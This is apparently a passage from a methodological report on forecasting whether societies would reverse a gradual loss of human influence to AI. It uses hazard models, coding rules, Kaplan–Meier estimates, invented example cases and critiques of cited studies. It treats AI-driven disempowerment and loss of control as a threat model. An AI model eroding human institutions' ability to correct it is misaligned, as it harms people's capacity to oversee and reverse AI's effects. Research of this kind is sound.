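If q is 0.7, r1 is 0.2 and r0 is 0.6, then P is 0.14 + 0.18, or 32%. Restricting the class to harms that weakened institutions is equivalent to setting q at 1, which gives 20%. Excluding all of those harms sets q at 0 and gives 60%.

Using an undivided class also assumes a value of q. A fifth of the 50 harms weakened institutions, so a forecaster who applies the overall rate of 52% to AI implicitly sets q at 0.2. That figure depends only on which harms the researcher happened to collect, and nothing about AI supports it. It is better to keep all the cases, record whether each one weakened correcting institutions, and report the rate for each group so that readers can supply their own q.

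The formula also shows how much the premise matters. With these rates, raising q by ten percentage points lowers P by four points. If r1 were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the same change would lower P by only one point, so two people who disagreed completely about AI's effect on institutions would still give similar forecasts.

Gradual disempowerment is by definition a loss of human influence, but q need not be 1. People could lose influence over hiring, investment and culture while legislatures and courts kept enough power to reverse the loss. Critics of the disempowerment argument add that people could still own the firms that profit from AI, and could use AI advisers to invest, follow politics and spot problems early. If the advice were honest, officials could see where events were heading and agree to change course.

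Defenders reply that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. People who live only on investments have no way to recover if they lose them, unlike people who lose their savings but can still work. Defenders also doubt that good advice would be enough, since political leaders already ignore plenty of it. A count of past harms can only supply r1 and r0, so it cannot settle these arguments about how AI will affect society.

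Even r1 may be too high if AI ends institutions' dependence on people, which no past harm did. A forecaster can give this possibility its own term. Suppose there is a 30% chance that institutions stay strong, a 50% chance that AI weakens them about as much as past harms did, and a 20% chance that it weakens them more than any precedent, with a correction rate of 5% in that last case. The forecast is then

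0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 29%

The 5% is a guess with no reference class behind it, but writing it down separately lets others challenge it without rejecting the rest of the calculation.

### Reading weakness back from failure

A researcher who knows that a society failed to correct a harm can easily blame weak institutions, because almost every long-lasting harm has a captured regulator or a bribed politician somewhere in its history. When a society succeeded, the same researcher may infer that its institutions were sound.

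This habit can create a difference where none exists. Suppose that 20 of 40 harms weakened correcting institutions and 20 did not, and that societies corrected ten in each group, so the true correction rate is 50% in both. Now suppose that assessors who know the outcomes mislabel half of the cases that don't fit their expectations. They classify five uncorrected harms as having weakened institutions when they had not, and five corrected harms as having left institutions intact when they had weakened them.

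| Group | Corrected | Uncorrected | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as weakening institutions | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Labelled as leaving them intact | 15 | 5 | 75% |

It now seems that a feature with no effect cuts the correction rate to a third. Adding more cases won't fix this, because assessors will mislabel the new ones in the same way.

The remedy is to code only what people could have known at the onset of each harm:

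1. Set the onset at the first credible warning, and give assessors only documents written by then.
2. Identify who had the power to stop the harm at that date.
3. Ask whether the harm's further spread would cut their votes, revenue, information or bargaining power.
4. Record a yes if it would clearly cut at least one of these, and note which.

The assessors should also guess how each case ended. If they guess much better than chance, they may have recognised the case, or the documents may give away the outcome. The researcher should then have someone else code the case.

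This rule would exclude asbestos in 1898, because its spread would make more workers ill but would not reduce the powers of Parliament or the factory inspectors. Growing government debt would qualify, because interest payments use up revenue that could otherwise repay the debt. The restricted class is therefore larger than it first appears, since it would contain some ordinary fiscal problems as well as attacks on democracy.

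The removal of Black voters from the rolls in the American South also qualifies. Mississippi adopted a poll tax and a literacy test in its constitution of 1890, and other southern states followed with similar measures. Anyone could see at the time that these rules would take votes from the people with most reason to repeal them. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act 75 years after Mississippi adopted its constitution. An assessor who knew about the Act might decide that American institutions had been strong enough all along and leave the case out, but the case is still included under the rule.

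The case also shows that a harm can weaken some institutions while others remain able to act. Much of the pressure on the southern states came from federal courts, a national civil rights movement and voters elsewhere in the country. Assessors should therefore record whether the harm left intact any institution able to correct it. If AI spread through every large economy at once, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, there might be no such institution, and the Voting Rights Act would be a poor precedent.

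The rule should count only losses to those who could stop the harm, and ignore gains to those who profit from it. Any profitable industry can pay for lobbying, so counting such gains would put most commercial harms in the restricted class, and the distinction would lose its purpose.

Classifying harms by how they looked at onset puts some in the wrong group, because a harm that seemed to pose no threat to institutions may later damage them, and one that seemed threatening may not. If a fifth of the cases in each group are there by mistake, true correction rates of 20% and 60% will appear as 28% and 52%. These errors make the difference look smaller than it is, whereas coding with hindsight can produce a difference where none exists. Judging by onset also treats past cases the same way as AI, since forecasters have to judge AI's effect on institutions before they know the outcome.

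For AI, the answer to the rule's main question depends on how much human labour it replaces. If it replaces most workers, the answer is yes for bargaining power. The effect on government revenue is less clear, since a state could tax AI profits instead of wages. People who expect AI mostly to assist workers may answer no throughout, and q is the probability a forecaster gives to their being wrong.

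### Institutions that were already weak

Some writers object that the disempowerment argument starts from an idealised present. Even today, a majority of citizens could not reliably get a company to switch off a data centre, because legal rights and procedures can block them. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy issues from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that most citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. If institutions were failing before AI, then AI may be only a small part of the problem, or it may be spreading through a society that has already lost much of its ability to respond.

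One reply is that a large and determined majority in a legislature can still pass a law, including one that closes a data centre. Also, much of what Gilens and Page describe is a transfer of influence from some people to others, whereas gradual disempowerment is a loss for people as a whole. But the objection does identify a gap in the coding, since a yes or no on whether a harm weakened institutions doesn't show how strong they were when it began. A harm may weaken strong institutions, or it may begin when they are already weak and leave them unchanged. Assessors should therefore record the institutions' initial condition and any later change separately.

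The weakness of today's institutions would justify lowering the forecast only if they are weaker than institutions were when the past harms began. Otherwise, the historical rates already reflect that weakness, and lowering the forecast would count it twice. In 1898, when Lucy Deane reported on asbestos dust, no women and only about 60% of men could vote in British parliamentary elections. Many of the other past harms also began under governments that would look unresponsive today.

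### When the chance of correction declines

The hazard of correction is the yearly rate at which societies correct harms that are still uncorrected. The strength of institutions at the onset affects this hazard in the first year, and any weakening affects it in the years that follow, a difference that a single correction rate hides.

Suppose the hazard is 5% a year. If it stays constant, the chance that a society has corrected the harm after t years is

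1 − exp(−0.05t)

The probability of correction is 63% after 20 years and 92% after 50. Under a constant hazard, it approaches 100% over time, although the harm continues until correction happens.

Now suppose that the harm weakens correcting institutions and the hazard decays by 8% a year, so that after t years it is 0.05 × exp(−0.08t). Adding up the hazard over all future years gives 0.05/0.08, or 0.625, instead of an unlimited total. The chance that the society ever corrects the harm is

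1 − exp(−0.05/0.08) ≈ 46%

The table compares these cases with one in which the hazard grows by 8% a year.

| Hazard of correction | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 5% | 39% | 63% | 92% | 100% |
| Starts at 5%, falls 8% a year | 29% | 39% | 46% | 46% |
| Starts at 5%, rises 8% a year | 54% | 92% | Over 99% | 100% |

If the hazard of correction falls over time, nearly all the chance of correction comes early. A harm still uncorrected after ten years has a 24% chance of ever being corrected, and after 20 years the chance is 12%. That societies have often corrected harms late would then offer little reassurance, because those harms may have had a steady hazard of correction.

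The initial hazard of correction matters more when the hazard declines over time. If weak institutions lower the initial hazard from 5% to 2% and it then stays constant, the harm is still corrected eventually, but it takes longer. If the hazard instead decays by 8% a year, the same reduction lowers the chance of ever correcting the harm from 46% to 22%.

Long follow-up is essential for telling these patterns apart. After ten years, the constant and falling hazards give correction rates of 39% and 29%, and a researcher would need about 340 harms of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. After 50 years, the rates are 92% and 46%, and about 15 harms of each kind would be enough. A small class of old harms can therefore be more useful here than a large class of recent ones.

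### The basis for an 8% erosion rate

The 8% has a weak source in the AI literature. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions neglect slow structural risks because visible crises take up their attention. AI systems that select information for its emotional pull would make this worse. Human deliberation would look slow and expensive by comparison, so institutions would hand more decisions to AI. Experts in prevention would move to emergency work or leave, and the institutions would lose the skill to challenge the AI's recommendations.

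Sahoo expresses this as an equation for human capacity, meaning an institution's ability to contest and change AI recommendations:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − δD − α)

D is the share of decisions the institution delegates to AI, δ is the erosion rate of 8%, and α is a further loss of 9% that applies only in years when the capacity goes unused. An institution loses 4% a year if it delegates half its decisions but keeps using its capacity, and 17% if it delegates everything and stops using it. Below a certain threshold, rebuilding the capacity would cost too much to compete with AI, and Sahoo calls the loss irreversible.

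With the baseline values, institutions reach the threshold in 15 to 20 years. Lower loss rates extend this to 40 to 50 years, and higher ones shorten it to 8 to 12. Sahoo concluded that the date is uncertain but the outcome is robust. The equation makes that outcome almost inevitable because it includes losses of capacity but no gains, even though an institution can train staff, hire experts or take decisions back from AI. For the same reason, the equation cannot produce the recovery that Sahoo reports for a full redesign of governance.

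The dates also follow closely from the assumed rates. At full delegation with idle capacity, the three scenarios would reduce capacity by 5%, 17% and 30% a year, leaving a tenth of the starting level after about 45, 12 and 6 years. A real test of robustness would include recovery. If training restored 5% of capacity a year, an institution that delegated half its decisions and used its remaining capacity would gain about 1% a year instead of losing 4%.

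The sources that Sahoo cites for the 8% figure give it little support. The closest match is a 1989 book by John Donahue, which Sahoo credits with documenting losses of about 8% a year as Britain privatised its prison service, but Britain's first privately run prison did not open until 1992. Sahoo cites Leggett's *Feeding the Beast* for losses of 10% to 15% when staff change roles, but Leggett argues that corporate capitalism may already be a dangerous superintelligence. Sahoo also cites Argote and Miron-Spektor's *Organizational Learning* for losses of 5% to 15% in outsourced manufacturing, but it sets out a theoretical framework for how organisations turn experience into knowledge.

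The evidence on people working with AI is no better. Sahoo reports that Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a monthly decline of 10% to 15% in people's ability to correct AI decisions. In their experiment, online workers played a game in which they inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from a fallible AI. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. On average, their choices improved over the rounds because they learned when the AI was likely to be wrong. Their oversight therefore improved, but the game gave immediate feedback, which a caseworker reviewing benefit decisions may never get.

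Sahoo cites *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) for a yearly gap of 12% to 15% between human and AI abilities. The paper contains case studies of how people interact with learning systems, and Amershi and colleagues recommend involving users in the design of these systems. The 9% loss from disuse rests partly on *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* (Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown, 2009), which Sahoo cites for a monthly loss of complex skills. Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that the passage of time is not the main cause of forgetting in short-term memory.

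Sahoo also treats monthly losses of 10% to 15% as evidence for yearly losses of the same size. Compounded over 12 months, these losses would come to between 72% and 86%. If the monthly figures were sound, they would contradict the 8% figure instead of supporting it.

Sahoo also tests the argument against the US federal budget. Spending classified as preventive fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after inflation, or 2.8% a year, and did not recover when the economy did. Sahoo describes this as a drop from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so the percentages must refer to a much smaller total. Most of the decline came before governments delegated much to AI, and a smaller budget is not itself a loss of skill. Sahoo acknowledges that the parameters are uncertain and that one country's budget is not enough to validate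 the model.

Two studies, however, suggest that organisations forget less than earlier research had found. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined original records of American wartime shipbuilding, a well-known case of organisational forgetting, and found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier studies had. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes a study of two aircraft makers by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. Costs rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. After the economists accounted for strikes, parts shortages and airlines' demands for spares, forgetting explained much less of the change in costs than earlier work had suggested.

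These studies cast doubt on a large automatic loss of knowledge, but they don't show that delegation to AI would be harmless. During the strikes, supervisors and managers ran the production lines, which preserved their knowledge of the work. An agency that gave a whole function to AI for 20 years might have nobody left who had ever done it. How fast knowledge erodes seems to depend on whether some people keep practising, which is a better guide for research than a single percentage.

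Even if the figure for lost capacity were correct, the hazard of correction would fall at the same rate only if it were proportional to capacity. Forecasters should therefore treat the 8% decay as an illustration and show results for other values. Sahoo considers decay rates (δ) from 3% to 15% a year. With an initial hazard of 5%, the chance of ever correcting the harm is 81% at the lowest rate and 28% at the highest.

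### When harm provokes resistance

The hazard could also rise. Jedlička expects people to organise as they feel their freedom shrinking, and a harm that affects more people each year gives more of them a reason to act.

Both processes could operate at once. Suppose people's motivation to resist grows at a rate g while their power to act on it decays at a rate k, and the hazard is proportional to the product of the two. After t years the hazard is

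0.05 × exp((g − k)t)

If motivation grows at least as fast as power decays, correction is eventually certain. If it grows more slowly, the chance of ever correcting the harm is

1 − exp(−0.05/(k − g))

With power decaying by 8% a year and motivation growing by 5%, the chance is 81%, compared with 46% if motivation stays the same. Jedlička and Kulveit could each be right about the direction of the effect they describe, and the outcome would depend on which effect is faster. The formula probably overstates resistance in the long run, because motivation cannot grow without limit. Once almost everyone objects, further losses of power lower the hazard again.

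History could help estimate the balance, but a declining rate of correction does not by itself show that harms weaken institutions. Suppose half of all harms have a constant hazard of correction of 10% a year and the other half have a constant hazard of 1%. The average starts at 5.5%. After 20 years, societies have corrected most of the easy harms, and the average hazard among those that remain has fallen by more than half, to 2.3%, although no society has become less able to act.

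Researchers can partly separate the two explanations by comparing, over time, harms that threatened correcting institutions at the onset with harms that did not. If weakening matters, the hazard should fall faster in the first group. A greater mix of easy and hard cases in that group could produce the same pattern, so researchers also need to check in each case whether unions lost members, courts lost jurisdiction or newspapers closed before attempts at correction began to fail. If the attempts failed first, institutional weakening was not the original obstacle.

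## A procedure for building the class, with a worked example

The six collections of past cases differ in where the cases came from, and this largely explains which outcomes each one favours.

| Collection | Sampling frame | Entry rule | Outcome recorded | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams's list | Memory | Predicted disaster that seemed not to happen | Disaster avoided | Contains only apparent successes |
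| European Environment Agency | Hazards known to experts | Well-known harm with an early warning | Dates and costs of action | Favours late responses |
| Lobbying study | Reports to Congress | Issue named by a randomly drawn lobbyist | Policy change within four years | Omits issues without lobbyists |
| Fish stocks | Stocks that scientists assess | Enough data for an estimate | Biomass against a target | Favours valuable, managed stocks |
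| V-Dem | Yearly scores for almost every country | Total fall of at least 0.10 | Breakdown or recovery | Omits declines halted early |
| CrisisDB | Crises identified by historians | High stress and adequate records | Consequences and reforms | Omits prevented crises and quiet losses |

The lobbying study and V-Dem come closest to a usable class, because their compilers did not choose cases by how they ended. But the lobbying study followed its issues for only four years, and V-Dem covers only one kind of harm. A class of slow losses of influence needs an equally neutral source of cases and several decades of follow-up. The procedure has seven steps:

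1. Define the harm, its onset and the unit that counts as one case.
2. Choose a sampling frame that someone made before the outcomes were known.
3. Write the inclusion criteria.
4. Define correction and how long it must last.
5. Register the rules.
6. Have separate people code entry and outcome.
7. Publish the results under every defensible set of rules.

### Defining a case and choosing a frame

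The template in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) helps with the definitions. It breaks each question into a subject at risk, an opportunity for harm, a countable event and a timeframe. One of its questions is how many conversations there are each year in which an American user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them.

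For losses of influence, the question could be how many of the groups that complained of losing their say over a particular decision regained it within 50 years. The unit is one group in one country. The onset is the date of the first recorded complaint that cites evidence of a loss.

The sampling frame could be the old petitions to legislatures suggested earlier. Whatever the frame, the researcher should write down who cannot appear in it, since the omissions can be large. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to the US financial regulator. Private companies do not file these disclosures, so the study leaves out OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

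### Sample criteria

A petition would enter the class if it met all five of these criteria at the onset:

1. The group has at least 10,000 members in one country and can affect a specific kind of decision, for example by voting, bargaining or refusing to work.
2. A dated document in the frame complains that the group is losing this influence.
3. On a measure chosen in advance, the group's influence has fallen by at least a tenth in the previous 20 years.
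4. No single event accounts for more than half of that fall.
5. The influence has not simply passed to a larger group that used to have less of it.

The one-tenth threshold is low so that the class includes losses that people stopped early.

A loss counts as corrected if the group regains at least three-quarters of the influence it had lost at its lowest point, does so through a deliberate act such as a law, court ruling or strike, and keeps it for ten years. Recent recoveries cannot yet meet the ten-year condition, so the researcher should end the follow-up ten years before the records end. If the records run to 2025, only recoveries that began by 2015 count.

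### Three borderline cases

It is safest to test draft criteria on cases excluded from the sample, so that nobody adjusts a rule to suit the outcome of a sampled case.

**City voters in Tennessee.** Tennessee did not redraw its legislative districts for six decades after 1901, while its cities grew. City residents kept roughly the same number of seats, but each seat represented more and more of them. They lost influence measured by seats per voter but not by total seats, so criterion 3 has to specify which measure to use. The case qualifies if the measure is seats per voter. A group of voters sued in 1959, and in 1964 the Supreme Court required states to draw districts of roughly equal population. The correction took about five years from the lawsuit, but more than 60 from the last redrawing. Rural voters could then complain that they had lost influence, but their complaint fails criterion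 4, because a court ruling caused most of the loss, and criterion 5, because the influence passed to a larger group.

Criterion 5 is a moral judgment as well as a technical rule. Without it, every extension of the vote would count as a harm to those who could already vote. Some readers will object to it, so the researcher should also report the rate calculated without it.

British handloom weavers petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage in 1808, and the House of Commons refused. Their pay continued to fall as factories adopted power looms, and by the 1860s few handloom weavers were left. The case qualifies if influence is measured by the pay they could bargain for, although pay can also fall for reasons unrelated to bargaining power. The researcher should record the case as uncorrected through the end of the follow-up, because the weavers never regained their influence. Their complaints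 stopped because the group had almost disappeared, so the silence doesn't count as a correction, and the case isn't censored because the outcome is known. AI could produce many cases like this by eliminating occupations.

**American union members.** About a third of American workers belonged to unions in the mid-1950s, and about a tenth do now. Unions protested strongly against a 1947 law that restricted them, but that complaint fails criterion 3 because membership had not yet fallen. The onset is the early 1960s at the earliest, when the share of workers in unions had fallen by about a tenth. Some workers may have left because they no longer wanted a union, but the case still qualifies because the criteria count a loss of influence whatever its cause. It remains uncorrected. Treating government employees as a separate group would change the count, because many of them gained bargaining rights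 in the 1960s and 1970s while union membership in private companies was shrinking.

A trial run can also show whether the criteria are too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues count partial matches, which meet only part of a definition, and suggest revising the definition if these greatly outnumber the full matches. For petitions, the researcher should do this before anyone looks up the outcomes.

### Registering the rules and coding the cases

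To register the rules, the researcher deposits a dated copy in a public archive before anyone traces the outcomes. The researcher can correct a mistake later, but must also report the result under the original rules. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, look forward to registering their predictions in a similar way before experiments that measure how much AI helps cyber attackers.

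One team then decides which petitions qualify, using only documents from before the onset, and another traces what happened to each group. Two people should code each case independently, and the researcher should report how far they agree beyond chance. Suppose two coders each accept half of 100 petitions and agree on 80 of them. Random guessing would produce about 50 agreements, so the coders achieved 30 of the 50 further agreements possible, which is a score of 0.6 on a common measure called Cohen's kappa.

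The researcher can also check that the coders are paying attention by slipping a few altered case files in among the real ones. In a similar test, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities an expert had to review, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three.

Coders should also be allowed to say they don't know. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate if experts cannot agree or if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. A coder who loses track of a group after 12 years should record the case as censored at year 12 rather than guess how it ended.

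The last step is to publish the rate under every defensible set of rules. Five choices with two options each produce 32 sets and 32 rates. The researcher should also show which choice changes the rate most. Opponents should agree on the list of options beforehand.

### Ten harms and three correction rates

Suppose a researcher has followed ten harms. Societies corrected four of them, at years 8, 15, 22 and 40. Another four are censored, because their records stop at years 10, 12, 30 and 35 with the harm still uncorrected. The last two were still uncorrected at year 60.

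Dividing the four corrections by all ten harms gives 40%. This treats every censored case as a failure, although societies may have corrected some of them after the records stopped. Dropping the censored cases gives four out of six, or 67%. This discards evidence, because the harm censored at year 35 had gone uncorrected for longer than three of the four corrected harms had.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive, counts each case for as long as there are records of it. At each year with a correction, the researcher takes these steps:

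1. Count the harms that are still uncorrected and still under observation just before the correction.
2. Calculate the share of these that remain uncorrected afterwards.
3. Multiply this share by the shares from all earlier corrections.
4. Subtract the result from 100% to get the share corrected so far.

| Year | Harms under observation | Share left uncorrected at this step | Running product | Corrected so far |
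|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% | 10% |
| 15 | 7 | 6/7 | 77% | 23% |
| 22 | 6 | 5/6 | 64% | 36% |
| 40 | 3 | 2/3 | 43% | 57% |

Only seven harms are under observation at year 15, because societies had corrected one and the records of two others had stopped. In symbols, if dᵢ is the number of corrections in year i and nᵢ the number of harms under observation just before them, then

share corrected by year t = 1 − ∏(1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

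where the product covers all the years with corrections up to t. The estimate is 57% by year 50 but only 23% by year 15. A base rate of correction therefore means little without a time limit.

With ten cases, both figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 93% for year 50 and 6% to 66% for year 15. The single correction at year 40 raises the year-50 estimate by 21 percentage points, because only three harms were still under observation at that point.

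The method also assumes that censored harms were as likely to be corrected later as those that stayed under observation. This is reasonable if the records stop because the study ended, but not if they stop because a government closed the archive or banned the group. Without the assumption, we can conclude only that societies corrected between 40% and 80% of the ten harms by year 50, depending on what happened to the four censored cases. If the records for the harms censored at years 30 and 35 stopped because the affected groups had disappeared, like the weavers, those harms should stay in the count as uncorrected, and the estimate for year 50 falls from 57% to 49%.

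Two ordinary disagreements about the rules have an even larger effect. Suppose the correction at year 40 lasted only six years, and the two cases still uncorrected at year 60 were the same harm in neighbouring countries.

| Estimate by year 50 | Neighbours count as two cases | Neighbours count as one case |
|---|---|---|
| Six years is long enough | 57% | 70% |
| Correction must last ten years | 36% | 41% |

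### When cases are not independent

Counting countries separately makes a class look larger than it is, because countries copy one another, trade with one another and sometimes act together. For example, the European Union's 1999 decision to ban asbestos bound every member state, so a researcher who recorded each state's ban as a separate correction would count one decision many times.

Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of any two countries facing the same harm. It is 0 if one country's outcome says nothing about another's, and 1 if all of them always end the same way. If n countries face the harm and each has a probability p of correcting it, the variance of the observed correction rate is

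p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With m independent cases the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For one harm in 40 countries with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent cases, m, is 40/20.5, or about two. Adding more countries hardly helps, because m can't exceed 1/ρ, which is two here. With a correlation of 0.1, the 40 countries would count as about eight independent cases.

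Adding different harms helps much more. Ten unrelated harms, each followed in 40 countries with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 20 independent cases, far fewer than the 400 rows in the spreadsheet but ten times as many as one harm provides. The researcher can estimate the correlation, ρ, by measuring how much less outcomes vary between countries facing the same harm than between different harms. To get a confidence interval that accounts for this correlation, the researcher can recalculate the rate many times, each time drawing harms at random and keeping all of a harm's countries together.

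### Matching the time window to the pace of AI

To apply such a rate to AI, a forecaster must decide how long people would have to respond. This window runs from the onset of the loss until people can no longer reverse it. Nobody has forecast that end date directly, and forecasts of AI's abilities, the nearest substitute, disagree widely.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field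 by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

These dates can come well before the end of the window. Firms and agencies need time to reorganise around AI, and Kapoor and colleagues expect this to set the pace. Even AI that outperforms every expert may depend on people to build and maintain its hardware. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra argues that AI able to sustain and expand itself without people is nearly imminent, while Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never arrive. But people could lose their leverage long before AI becomes self-sufficient, since a state that needs only a few thousand technicians does not need the cooperation of everyone else.

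Historical base rates do not settle the timing either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a method by Tom Davidson that treats AI research as a series of trials, each with some chance of success. The method's central estimate ranges from the 2030s to mid-century, depending on what counts as a trial and how fast research inputs grow.

The recent record favours shorter windows. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. This is evidence about AI's abilities, not about how quickly institutions come to rely on them.

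A forecaster can therefore try several windows. The Kaplan–Meier figures give the chance of correction if societies respond to AI as quickly as they did to past harms. But a faster harm may provoke a faster response, because people notice sudden changes more easily. If societies respond b times as fast as in the past, a window of W years for AI corresponds to bW years in the historical record. The table applies this to the ten invented harms, using a 50-year window to represent slow institutional change.

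| Window | Same speed as before | Twice as fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years, to 2030 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 14 years, to 2040 | 10% | 36% | 57% |
| 50 years | 57% | Beyond the records | Beyond the records |

None of the ten cases was corrected within four years, but the true rate could still be as high as 31% rather than the observed 0%. News and protest now spread faster than they did a century ago, but elections and court cases still take years. A forecaster who assumes a much faster response should therefore name the institution that would deliver it.

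The estimate also depends on the choice of onset. If the loss of influence began in 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, 2040 falls in year 18 instead of year 14. The estimate at the old speed then rises from 10% to 23%, because the window includes the correction at year 15. With only ten harms in the class, a four-year shift in onset can more than double the estimate.

A forecaster who is unsure about the window should average the chances of correction, not the windows. Suppose the forecaster gives 40% to the four-year window, 40% to the 14-year window and 20% to the 50-year window. At the old speed, the chance of correction is

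0.4 × 0% + 0.4 × 10% + 0.2 × 57% ≈ 15%

The average window is about 17 years, and looking up that single figure would give 23%.

### Adjusting for differences

After choosing a window, the forecaster can adjust the rate for other differences between AI and past harms. The forecaster should list each adjustment separately, next to the unadjusted rate, with its size and the reason for it. Applying each adjustment by multiplying the odds (the chance of correction divided by the chance of no correction) keeps the adjusted rate between 0% and 100%.

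Suppose the starting rate is 23%, or odds of 0.30. A forecaster who thinks that AI's profits will pay for unusually strong opposition might halve the odds, which lowers the rate to 13%. If the forecaster also thinks that modern societies detect problems sooner and multiplies the odds by 1.5, the rate rises to 18%.

The forecaster must also avoid adjusting twice for the same difference. Someone who has already shortened the window because AI is fast should not also lower the odds for its speed. Likewise, if the class contains only harms that weakened institutions, the forecaster should not lower the odds for that weakness, which the class already reflects. The window should measure how long people have if they do not act, so the forecaster should not lengthen it to allow for a deliberate slowdown of AI by governments, which would be part of the correction being forecast. Lifland's dates are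 suitable because they assume no such slowdown.

### Base rates in AI risk modelling

Researchers who model AI risks already use base rates, mostly for misuse. Murray and colleagues build a model in six steps. They choose scenarios, break each into measurable parts, estimate the risk without AI, select indicators of AI's abilities, ask experts how those abilities would change each part, and combine the answers. Their estimate of the risk without AI relies heavily on how often similar events have happened.

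*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyber attack. Its baseline figures come from cybersecurity media, government agencies, police, security companies and consultants, mostly from the two or three years before attackers widely used AI. Cybersecurity experts then reviewed the figures, and the modellers usually accepted their changes. This is a practical way to fill gaps in the data, but companies that sell protection mainly see attacks on their own customers and benefit commercially when the threat looks serious.

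The method does not transfer easily to gradual disempowerment. Murray and colleagues do not claim that it works for diffuse risks that build up through a chain of effects over time, such as labour market disruption. They also note that a baseline without AI applies differently when the risk is losing control of the AI itself. Their scenarios favour historically common attacks. They think this may be justified for forecasts of the next 12 months, because new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the total. That justification would be much weaker for a forecast covering decades.

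*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts, who worried that historical data suffer from selective reporting, with developers publicising good results but not failures. Records often show that an incident happened but not what part AI played. Estimates of damage vary so much between sources that testing a model against the past is hard. For loss of control, Jackson and colleagues find no historical analogues.

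They also criticise models that treat their inputs as independent. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45, but most current models set every correlation to zero. This matters for forecasts of correction when one cause affects several inputs. For example, fast automation would both shorten the window and weaken labour's bargaining power, so a forecaster should not vary the two separately.

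Jackson and colleagues recommend running several models and comparing the results, since similar results from models with different assumptions are reassuring, and differences show which assumptions matter. The same reasoning supports publishing a correction rate under many sets of rules. They add that the same response can work best across models even when the estimates of damage differ. Likewise, two sets of rules might give correction rates of 36% and 70% but both show that societies correct harms more often when courts stay independent.

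### Reporting bias in AI incident records

A researcher might look for recent losses of influence to add to the class in AI incident databases, which collect reports of harm, mainly from the news. Mengesha and colleagues explain why slow harms rarely reach these databases. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and its definition of an incident must cover the case. If a dramatic accident has a 90% chance of passing each of these six stages, it has a 53% chance of entering the database. A slow, diffuse harm with a 50% chance at each stage has a 1.6% chance, so the accident is about 34 times as likely to appear.

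Changes in the number of reports are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that reports increase as public interest in AI grows, but each incident gets less coverage as AI becomes routine. A falling count could mean that a harm is disappearing or that journalists no longer consider it news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to separate these effects by dividing incidents by a measure of use, such as miles driven by autonomous cars, and adjusting for reporting delays and public attention, measured by Google searches. This works best for harms with a specific date. A gradual transfer of decisions from caseworkers to software may never produce a dated incident to count.

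*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends reporting a range that widens with the share of unreported incidents, much like the bounds for unmeasured fish stocks. It also recommends recording near misses, which are failures that someone catches before they do harm. Airlines have long had a confidential system for reporting near misses, while hospitals and online platforms have less standardized systems. For slow losses of influence, the equivalent of a near miss is a complaint that an institution resolved before the loss reached one-tenth. Such complaints would not qualify as cases under criterion 3, but a researcher could count them separately to estimate how many early corrections the class leaves out.
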